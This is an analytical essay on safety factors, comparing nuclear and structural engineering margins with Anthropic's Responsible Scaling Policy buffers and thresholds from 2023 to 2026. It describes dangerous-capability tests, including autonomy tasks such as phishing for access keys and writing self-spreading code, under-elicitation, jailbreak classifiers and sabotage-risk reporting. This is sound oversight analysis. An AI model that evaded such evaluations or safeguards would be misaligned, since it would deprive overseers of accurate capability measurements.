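The regulation dates from 1974, and researchers later discovered other ways for cladding to become brittle. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria in response. The staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2016, and they returned it in April 2024 without adopting it.

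Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. According to NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), he argued that people misunderstood the technical basis for both limits, and that calculations for the part of a fuel rod that bursts were highly uncertain. Fuel that had been in the reactor long enough could also break up and escape through the burst, which the limits did not prevent. Meyer proposed limiting ruptures instead, to at most 1% of fuel rods in an accident with a small break and 10% in one with a large break. German reactors reportedly have to meet these limits.

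Two fuel suppliers and two industry groups opposed the petition. The NRC denied it in July 2025, saying it preferred a risk-based approach over fixed limits of this kind. It also said it had reasonable assurance that, at currently allowed levels of fuel use, any escaping fuel would not seriously obstruct cooling. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the agency also rejected two earlier petitions from Mark Leyse, which used experiments on severely damaged fuel to challenge the criteria.

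So an operator can demonstrate compliance to 95% confidence while specialists still dispute how much protection compliance provides. An AI developer could be in the same position if it carefully measured a model against a threshold set without good grounds.

### A margin without a number

Contractors run most of the laboratories, weapons plants and other nuclear facilities owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE). In its *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2013), DOE told contractors to ask for approval before making any change that could make an accident more likely or more harmful, create a new type of accident, or reduce a margin of safety.

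The guide defined this margin as the range between the worst condition in the safety analysis and "the worst-case value known to be safe". Like the toxicologists' dose, the second value was a level that people had reason to trust, deliberately used instead of the predicted failure point. Some margins had no number, for example when they lay in the cautious assumptions of a computer model. In those cases, knowing whether a change would increase or reduce the margin could be enough. A thicker wall on a pressure vessel probably increases safety, and a slower relay in a safety system probably reduces it.

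DOE also advised against letting contractors ignore increases in accident probability or consequences below a numerical threshold. It expected contractors to spend too much effort on calculations and to adjust their assumptions until the increase fell below the threshold. Such allowances can also accumulate. If a contractor could cut a margin by 9% without asking, ten successive cuts would leave 39% of it.

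A reduced margin meant that the decision belonged to DOE, not that the facility was unsafe. This makes the test attractive where nobody knows the failure point, but it doesn't show whether the original margin was large enough. The test would also be coarse for frontier AI. Developers mostly release models that are more capable than their old ones, so almost every release would reduce the capability margin and need review.

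DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) has since removed the "margin of safety" test from the criteria. DOE reasoned that the test had long brought no safety benefit because it flagged no changes that the other criteria missed, and that contractors spent time on its vague wording. Some commenters pointed out that the NRC had added further criteria when it made a similar change. DOE answered that the NRC applied those to large reactors but not to other kinds of facility. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the federal body overseeing DOE's defence facilities, had opposed the wider set of proposed changes. In *Recommendation 2020-1, 10 CFR 830, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2020), it agreed that the regulation needed updating but thought the proposal would erode it.

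DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) keeps the questions about accidents but drops those about margins. DOE had years of experience with a qualitative margin, contractors with detailed safety analyses, and the power to refuse a change, yet it found the idea too vague to be useful. This is relevant to the European rules for AI, which also call for a margin without giving a number.

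### Should probabilities replace fixed factors?

Engineers have argued for decades about whether to replace safety factors with probabilities of failure. In *Philosophical Aspects of Structural Design*, Su (1961) distinguished between a "required and available safety factor" and wanted to use statistics to settle the difference between the two. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* goes further and proposes the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and any single value of it means little by itself.

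A simple calculation shows why this is appealing. Two structures with an average strength of 200 tons and an average load of 100 tons both have a safety factor of 2. The calculation assumes that strength and load are independent and normally distributed.

| | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 15 tons | 20 tons | about 1 in 32,000 |
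| Structure B | 30 tons | 40 tons | about 1 in 44 |

The safety factor does not show this difference of more than 700 times. Isaac Elishakoff, an engineer who wrote a 2004 book on safety factors and reliability, derives safety factors from a required reliability. With this method, a designer who knows the variation can choose a larger factor for structure B.

The variation is hard to know. The figure of 1 in 32,000 depends on the far ends of the two bell curves, where there are hardly any data. It also holds only if engineers have thought of every way structure A could fail. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have missed one and, if they have, a 1 in 10 chance that the structure fails that way. That adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, about three times the calculated one.

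*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) argues that engineers should use both probabilities and safety factors. Doorn and Hansson find probabilities useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but think most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) treats safety factors as a method for reaching decisions from incomplete data. On this view, a factor of 100 need only be a sensible rule for people who can't wait for better evidence.

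A fixed safety factor covers some of what nobody has modelled, and how much is unknown. Extra strength helps a structure withstand an overlooked load, but it would not have helped the shuttle's O-rings, where officials had measured the wrong thing.

Practice is somewhere in between. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) says that probabilistic analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, yet engineers still add quality assurance and design structures to be robust. Nuclear regulation is moving further towards probabilities. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would let operators choose criteria based on risk or performance instead of the existing fixed ones. Operators could also use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant would make accidents at most minimally more likely or more severe.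 NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November 2026.

Nuclear operators can attempt this because they have decades of records on pumps, valves and pipes. AI testers can produce similar data on a model's performance by running more tests, so a confidence limit on measured capability is realistic. There is no comparable record of how much capability it takes to cause a catastrophe. Doorn and Hansson's argument for a fixed factor therefore applies most strongly to the danger threshold. A developer who chose a fixed factor could follow the toxicologists and publish a separate number, with a reason, for each uncertainty it covers.

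## Anthropic's sixfold buffer, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, Anthropic published a numerical required safety factor in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). It aimed for a "safety buffer" of 6x in effective compute between the level at which its tests would raise an alarm and the capabilities it was worried about, and it said how often it would test. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped the number because it had no reliable way of showing that the buffer existed.

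### How the protocol was meant to work

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but don't yet add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

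ASL-3 is therefore the danger threshold, and Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training a model that reached it. The difficulty was that a company can pass such a threshold without noticing. Models come in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time and usually some extra training. Anthropic set out this procedure:

1. Design the tests as "warning signs" that trigger below ASL-3, with a gap of about 6x in effective compute.
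2. Run them whenever effective compute has risen fourfold, even in the middle of a training run.
3. Run them every three months as well, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.
4. Use elicitation close to the best the company knows. The definition of ASL-3 includes anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training.
5. If a test triggers and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, activate them and continue training.
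6. If they aren't ready, pause training and find out whether the test was too cautious.

After a pause, Anthropic's next step depended on how close the model was to ASL-3. If the test had triggered more than 6x too early and the model was still far from ASL-3, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to ASL-3, it would keep training paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

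Anthropic also planned for the opposite mistake, where better elicitation shows that a model already on sale can pass the tests. It would then stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model altogether.

Anthropic could declare its test too cautious and change it, provided its board approved the change before training resumed. Airbus had no such option with its wing test. The option was reasonable for AI in 2023, when nobody had much experience setting thresholds for such tests, but it still allowed Anthropic to redefine failure after seeing a result, as NASA did with its cracked turbine blades.

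### The factor that remains between tests

Suppose the danger threshold is at 6 units of effective compute, so the alarm is at 1 unit.

| Moment | Effective compute | Realized factor |
|---|---|---|
| A test that the model just fails to trigger | just under 1 | just over 6 |
| The next test, after a fourfold rise | just under 4 | just over 1.5 |
| Danger threshold | 6 | 1 |

The 6x buffer determined where the alarm was, but it didn't ensure that models would stay that far from danger. Even if Anthropic followed its testing schedule exactly, the realized factor could fall to about 1.5 before the next test. Against a required factor of 6, that is a margin of safety of 1.5 ÷ 6 − 1, or −0.75.

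Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate and reaches 4 units on day 60, it will reach 6 units on day 90, so the testers have 30 days. If a faster run reaches 4 units on day 20, they have only 10 days.

The same factor of 1.5 must also cover other uncertainties. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, says a buffer should cover capability that testers fail to elicit, and should sometimes also provide months of warning or allow for later advances in elicitation. If weak elicitation makes a model appear to have only two-thirds of its real effective compute, that alone uses up the 1.5, and no training can safely continue during the tests.

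Anthropic explained the part of the buffer that covers the testing interval, but it did not divide the rest into separate factors, as a toxicologist would, or say why the total should be 6 rather than 5 or 10. It expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer or a test at every twofold rise. Testing that often would leave a factor of 3 for everything else.

### Inferring effective compute from performance

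A company can count the calculations in a training run, but not its effective compute, because nobody actually trains the same model again with the old methods. Anthropic planned to infer the figure from performance, for example from cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A developer could do this as follows:

1. Train several models of different sizes with the old methods and measure their loss.
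2. Fit a curve that relates loss to computation.
3. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. Read off how much computation the old methods would have needed to reach it.

The reading is sensitive to small errors because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, a fourfold rise in computation lowers it by only 6.7%, and a 1.5-fold rise lowers it by 2%. A 2% error in the loss or the fitted curve would therefore be as large as the effect of the whole 1.5-fold factor that remains between tests.

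The figure comes from performance, not raw computation. A model with a third as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on nine times as much text, needs about three times the computation but may perform no better. If so, its effective compute in Anthropic's sense has hardly changed.

Even with a perfect measurement of effective compute, a developer has to predict how dangerous abilities grow with it to know how far a model is from the danger threshold. Suppose a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks rises by 10 percentage points with every fourfold increase in effective compute, and danger begins at a score of 50%. A factor of 6 corresponds to about 13 points, so the developer should set the alarm at 37%. But if the score rises by 15 points per fourfold increase, 37% is only a factor of about 3.3 below danger. That is less than the interval between tests, so a model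 could go from just under the alarm to past the danger threshold before anyone tested it again.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, gives an example of how the company applied its measure of effective compute. The new model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test that required fixing bugs or adding features in real open-source software. Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable model, had solved 38%. Anthropic nevertheless found that the improvement fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would require a full round of tests.

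Both statements can be true, since an overall measure may rise modestly while one ability improves a lot. But coding is close to the abilities the policy was concerned with, and Anthropic's own autonomy tests for this model were similar to the coding test. A relevant skill had therefore changed a lot within a single testing interval.

Anthropic ran safety tests anyway, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly final version. The model did not exceed Anthropic's thresholds. The addendum gives no figure for the rise in effective compute and no curve from which to calculate one. Outsiders could not tell whether the rise was twofold or 3.9-fold, or check Anthropic's statement that it was less than fourfold.

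### The first full test

Anthropic first applied the whole protocol to Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes an alarm level for each of three kinds of risk:

| Risk | What would raise the alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | Passing at least half of five tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass | Failed at least three of the five |
| Biological weapons | Non-experts answer questions over 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone, or the model improves by 25% over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets | Below the alarm level |
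| Cyberattacks | At least one success in five attempts in two of six categories, and experts see a security researcher's intuition in the transcripts | Scored 30% on one task, but with substantial hints |

None of these levels is expressed in effective compute, so a model that passes half the tasks might be two, six or twenty times below the danger threshold. For biology, Anthropic said that experts found it hard to define a strict pass mark, so it set the bar relatively low. That provides some buffer, but nobody can state its size.

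The autonomy tasks were the most concrete. In one, the model had to set up an imitation of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collect customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a program that would spread across poorly protected computers. Anthropic chose tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. It counted a 10% success rate as a pass because it thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeded that often.

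That rule is cautious, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If it had the same 10% chance on each of the five tasks, it would trigger the alarm in only about 77% of tests. The testers also sometimes made fewer than ten attempts when the model was making no meaningful progress.

They sometimes began with an easier version of a task, which saved work because a model that failed it would also fail the full version. Claude 3 Opus passed an easier version of the imitation-service task that didn't require registering the web address. Anthropic considered the model clearly below the alarm level. It reported that the model failed at least three of the five tasks, so the model may have passed none, one or two, and two would have been one short of the alarm level.

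Anthropic acknowledged that its elicitation could improve and said that its thresholds had "additional margin" to allow for this. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), another post by Stein-Perlman, quotes a longer evaluation report from May 2024, in which the company said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". Its teams also informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of better elicitation, without further pretraining, would take the model past the autonomy alarm, although they expected to revise the alarm levels before the next round.

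This forecast was rough, but it was arguably more informative than the 6x figure because it gave readers some idea of how close the model was to the alarm and how quickly that might change.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The May 2024 report called the danger threshold a "red line" and the alert threshold a "yellow line". The red line was the dangerous capability itself, and the yellow line was a lower score beyond which testers could no longer rule that capability out. For autonomy, the yellow line was passing half of the five tasks.

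Version 1.0 of the policy had used the 50% figure in two ways. In the definition of ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that a model shows early signs of autonomous replication "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in an appendix. Anthropic described 50% in that appendix as a conservative choice meant to implement the safety buffer. A model that scores 50% therefore has a realized factor of 1 under the definition and about 6 under the appendix.

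Stein-Perlman relied on the definition to argue, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the policy had set 50% as the threshold for ASL-3 and that the later report had wrongly treated it as only a yellow line. If he was right, Anthropic had raised its danger threshold by relabelling the old one, without formally changing the policy. He added that Claude 3 Opus had not reached the threshold and that the underlying issue was not huge.

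Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that this was only a difference in terminology. He said staff used "yellow line" for the score at which they could no longer rule out the red-line capability. The company should adopt the next level's safeguards at that score, which ought to be lower than the score at which the capability is definitely present. He agreed that the term was confusing and said he thought Anthropic was trying to move away from it. Stein-Perlman was not convinced at first, because he saw nothing in the original policy that let the company judge whether a model scoring 50% really had ASL-3 abilities.

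Another commenter then compared the documents and, because the appendix called the five tasks examples and placeholders, took the red line to be a 50% pass rate across all tasks of that kind, of which the five were a sample. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman wrote "Mea culpa", withdrew the charge, and said he had corrected it everywhere he had made it publicly.

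The same commenter also pointed out that, if the five tasks are a fair sample, passing half of them is a poor yellow line because it isn't clearly below the red line. A model that can pass exactly half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and raising no alarm. For a model that can pass 60% of them, the chance is still 32%. The test gives early warning only if the five tasks are easier than the rest, or if counting one success in ten as a pass makes it lenient enough.

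The withdrawal therefore settled whether Anthropic had changed its rule, but not whether the yellow line was six times below the red line. The two levels needed separate names in Anthropic's policy and separate test results, like limit and ultimate loads in aviation.

### The review of October 2024

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, in which it reported several shortfalls:

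- It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer".

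Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The missed deadline is the easiest of these to check and the least important. Even if better post-training (improvements made after the main training run) tripled effective compute every year, three days would add less than 1%. The missing buffer is the serious failure, and no outsider could have discovered it from the published scores, because only Anthropic knew what its tests were designed to establish. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it.

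Anthropic reported the design problem in only one domain, which it did not name, but its explanation also applies to the others. If its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, then the 6x was uncertain even in domains where the testers had aimed for it.

Anthropic also judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Stein-Perlman disagreed, since the company had said the opposite about Claude 3 Opus and had now admitted to leaving out basic techniques. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, said more precisely that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the thresholds were far enough away that the model was unlikely to reach them even with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman also thought the risk of reaching them was low. This argument depends on the distance to the thresholds,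 which Anthropic had just said it couldn't predict with confidence.

### What replaced the number

On the same day, the company introduced version 2.0, which it kept with small revisions until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) drops the required 6x buffer and instead requires the company to make a case that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

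Staff first check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they fully assessed. It counts as such if its effective compute has risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The full assessment then has four parts:

- an analysis of who might cause harm with the model, and how
- tests that provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills
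- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources can't elicit those skills
- informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next assessment

Together these have to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. If it isn't, the company must act as though the model had passed the threshold. If a model is just below the threshold, the officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise.

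This is stricter than version 1.0 in one respect. Under that version, training could continue as long as no alarm went off, even if the test was poor. Now Anthropic has to argue that the model is safe, and failing to do so counts against the model. The forecasts also directly address the period that a buffer is meant to cover.

Without the number, readers can no longer compare a stated factor with a measured one. "Sufficiently far" has no unit and no required value, and company officers judge whether a model meets it. Stein-Perlman wrote that the procedure "isn't much more than CEO and RSO [Responsible Scaling Officer] decide" and that a more ambitious one would include strong third-party auditing. In its list of changes, Anthropic still called a precise buffer "an aspirational goal" but said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support one. Given what its review had found,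 dropping the number was more honest than keeping it.

Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often rather than well. It counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good measure of their effect.

A footnote in the same document does contain an informal estimate of that effect. Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew by about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for more computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training. The last figure makes it possible to see what the new schedule would have done to the old buffer. This is only an illustration, because the 6x no longer applied:

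- six months of post-training gains: √3 ≈ 1.73
- combined with a fourfold rise in effective compute from pretraining: 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9
- realized factor for a model that started just below the alarm: 6 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.87

The model would pass the danger threshold before its next full assessment. With the old three-month interval, the combined rise would be 4 × 1.32, or about 5.3, leaving a safety factor of 1.14.

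For this to happen, both limits have to be reached at about the same time. This is plausible because a fourfold rise takes a little under seven months at Anthropic's estimated rates for computation and algorithms. The weakest input is the factor of 3 per year for post-training gains, which Stein-Perlman suspected might be too high. A factor of 2 would give a combined rise of 5.7, just inside the old buffer, and a factor of 2.25 would match the buffer exactly. The three-month figure may also count some gains twice, because version 1.0 included fine-tuning in its definition of effective compute.

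The real interval could also be longer than six months. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic promised to make its preliminary checks "routinely", without saying how often. If staff checked a model at five and a half months and then at seven and a half, the combined rise could reach about 7.9-fold.

Finally, Anthropic changed the purpose of the autonomy tasks. Under version 2.0, a model that can do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks reaches a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since come to believe that these abilities did not call for ASL-3.

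The new danger threshold for autonomy was higher, so every model's distance from it grew without a new measurement. A realized factor calculated against the 2023 threshold therefore can't be compared with one calculated against its replacement. Claude 3 Opus had not reached the old threshold, so the change did not excuse a model that had failed.

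## Anthropic's models of 2025 and 2026: thresholds that tests could not rule out

After Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it still had to show that each new model was far enough below the company's danger thresholds. In May 2025 it could no longer show this for weapons. By early 2026 it could barely show it for AI research, and then it rewrote the policy.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

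Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. As currently worded, a model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

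Anthropic had not concluded that the model was that capable. Version 2 of its policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make a good case that the model hadn't. A cautious engineer would treat a beam of unknown strength the same way. Nobody could claim a realized factor above 1 for the model's capability, so the protection had to come from safeguards.

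The measurement closest to this threshold is an uplift trial. One group of people works on a task, such as planning how to acquire a weapon, using only the internet, and another group also has the model. Graders score both groups, and the developer divides the model group's average score by the internet-only group's. To get a safety factor, the developer also has to name the multiple that would worry it. If it names 5 and the groups average 20% without the model and 50% with it, the measured multiple is 2.5 and the realized safety factor is 5 ÷ 2.5, or 2.

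Such a factor is unreliable if the groups are small, because the internet group might as easily have averaged 15% or 25%, which would make the factor 1.5 or 2.5. The internet group's score also limits how large the multiple can be. If that score is 25%, even a perfect score with the model is only a fourfold improvement, so no model could reach the worrying multiple of 5. A developer that sets its threshold as a multiple should therefore check that the test can produce that multiple.

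In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards for ASL-3: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers as the model writes them, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. The current policy requires classifiers "at least as robust as" the company's first ones for this purpose. This sets a required level only relative to an earlier product, so an outsider would need test results for both sets of classifiers to check it.

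Anthropic also relaxed the security part of the standard in the same month that it began to depend on it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the requirement had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model.

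### When the research tests ran out

Anthropic also worried that models would automate AI research, which might bring every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone could prepare for it. In March 2025 it split its threshold for this risk into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level when it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

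In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of research skill. These tests could no longer distinguish an automated researcher from a model that is only good at short, well-defined tasks.

Anthropic therefore relied more on its own staff's estimates. Among the heaviest users, the median estimate was that the model made them about twice as productive, while the mean was over three times. A few high answers can produce this gap. For example, if nine people answer 2 and one answers 13, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, as METR found in an earlier study of programmers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the next model, it considered a staff survey weak evidence.

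Even an accurate survey would measure researchers' productivity, when the quantity needed is the rate of progress. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and computing power, so that it grows with the square root of each. Making a company's researchers twice as productive, which is equivalent to doubling its labour, would then speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, rather than 2.

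On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

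This was a sensible way to handle doubt. If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. A sabotage report covers much of the same material, so Anthropic did some of the required work without declaring that a model had crossed the threshold. But whether to declare a crossing now depended on judgement, and an outsider who disagreed could not cite a failed test.

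### What version 3 requires

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which centers on a table with three columns: capability levels, what the company plans to do at each level whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry.

Most of the recommendations say that, at each level, a developer should make a "strong argument" that some kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. At the lower weapons threshold, the argument must cover individuals and small teams, and at the higher one it must also cover well-resourced groups. At the research threshold, it must cover states, the company's own chief executive, and the models themselves. The argument has to be stronger for stronger attackers, but the recommendations don't give a probability or ratio for any level.

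Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. In version 2.2, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its promises in the new policy are conditional. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument. If all its closest competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. Outside those cases, it says it may still choose to pause.

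| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a danger threshold | 6x in effective compute, later "sufficiently far" | No required distance |
| When to assess again | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" |
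| If safeguards fall short | Don't train or deploy | Delay in stated cases that depend on competitors |
| AI research threshold | An entry-level researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | All research staff at costs within a factor of 5, or a doubled rate of progress |

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. First, total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Second, nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

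These reasons support different parts of the change. Competition may explain why Anthropic won't bind itself to a standard that others ignore, but it doesn't justify leaving numbers out of the standard, because an industry-wide recommendation could include a required factor even if no company promised to meet it alone. Anthropic has to justify the missing numbers by the immaturity of testing, and its experience with the sixfold buffer supports that explanation.

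In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still rests largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is fair to Anthropic, but commitments that a company states honestly can still be too weak to protect anyone.

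### A factor of 5 and a doubled rate

Two quantities remain, both in the research threshold. Since the July 2026 revision, Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

"Competitive cost" means within a factor of 5. If the human staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would count. This gives some early warning, because the models would cross the threshold before they became cheaper than people. If the price of a given ability fell fivefold each year, the warning would come about a year ahead. But the models must already be able to do everything the staff do, so the factor of 5 is not a safety factor on capability.

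Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated only if it observes or expects the rate of progress to double. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At the doubled rate, it would grow as much in one year as it normally does in two, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). With the company's 2024 estimate of 35-fold growth a year, the figure would be 1,225-fold (35 × 35).

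Anthropic has changed the baseline against which it measures doubling. In version 3.0, the baseline was the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. In version 3.4, the rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If the 2018–2024 rate is 1 and the fastest observed rate is 1.5, for example, the threshold rises from 2 to 3.

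The July revision also settles how the threshold applies when research gets harder. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools keep it constant, then AI has doubled what the rate would otherwise have been. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed. It explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. This fits the stated purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

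The policy has no alert threshold below this level, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible. If the danger starts at doubled progress, the required factor is 1. But METR describes the doubling threshold as an "early warning", which would put the danger above it, and the policy contains no estimate of how far above.

The higher weapons threshold has also changed. In version 3.0, a model had to significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Because the threshold now requires more ability but less harm, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a given model is closer to it or further away than before.

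### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes its arguments in Risk Reports. Each covers the publicly available models and the riskier internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

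An outsider can check many of the numbers in this procedure, such as the three-to-six-month interval. The company must also show the full text to at least 200 employees and disclose that it has made redactions. It must commission an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions.

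The arguments themselves are harder to check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models and grades most of them in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it did.

Readers have to supply their own numbers for these phrases. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 60% and 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not contain it is between 0.01 × 0.2 and 0.05 × 0.4, or between 0.2% and 2%. Anthropic might well be unable to narrow this tenfold range, but without a stated limit, readers have nothing to compare even the midpoint with.

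Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic at several points essentially conceded objections like his but did not change its conclusions. He also found it odd that Anthropic's report did not include cyberattacks among the main threats, though he understood the argument that they were not catastrophic enough on their own.

A developer's wording can also soften a numerical result. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range the company associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are real defects, but they existed before the model took the test, and the use of simulated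 people would have made a low score equally weak evidence of safety.

### An acceleration just below two

The doubled rate gives outsiders their best chance to calculate a safety factor, because it compares two rates of progress. Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. The index has no true zero, so dividing one model's score by another's means little. Dividing one rate of increase by another can still make sense, because rates don't depend on where zero is. However, a point on the index must mean the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

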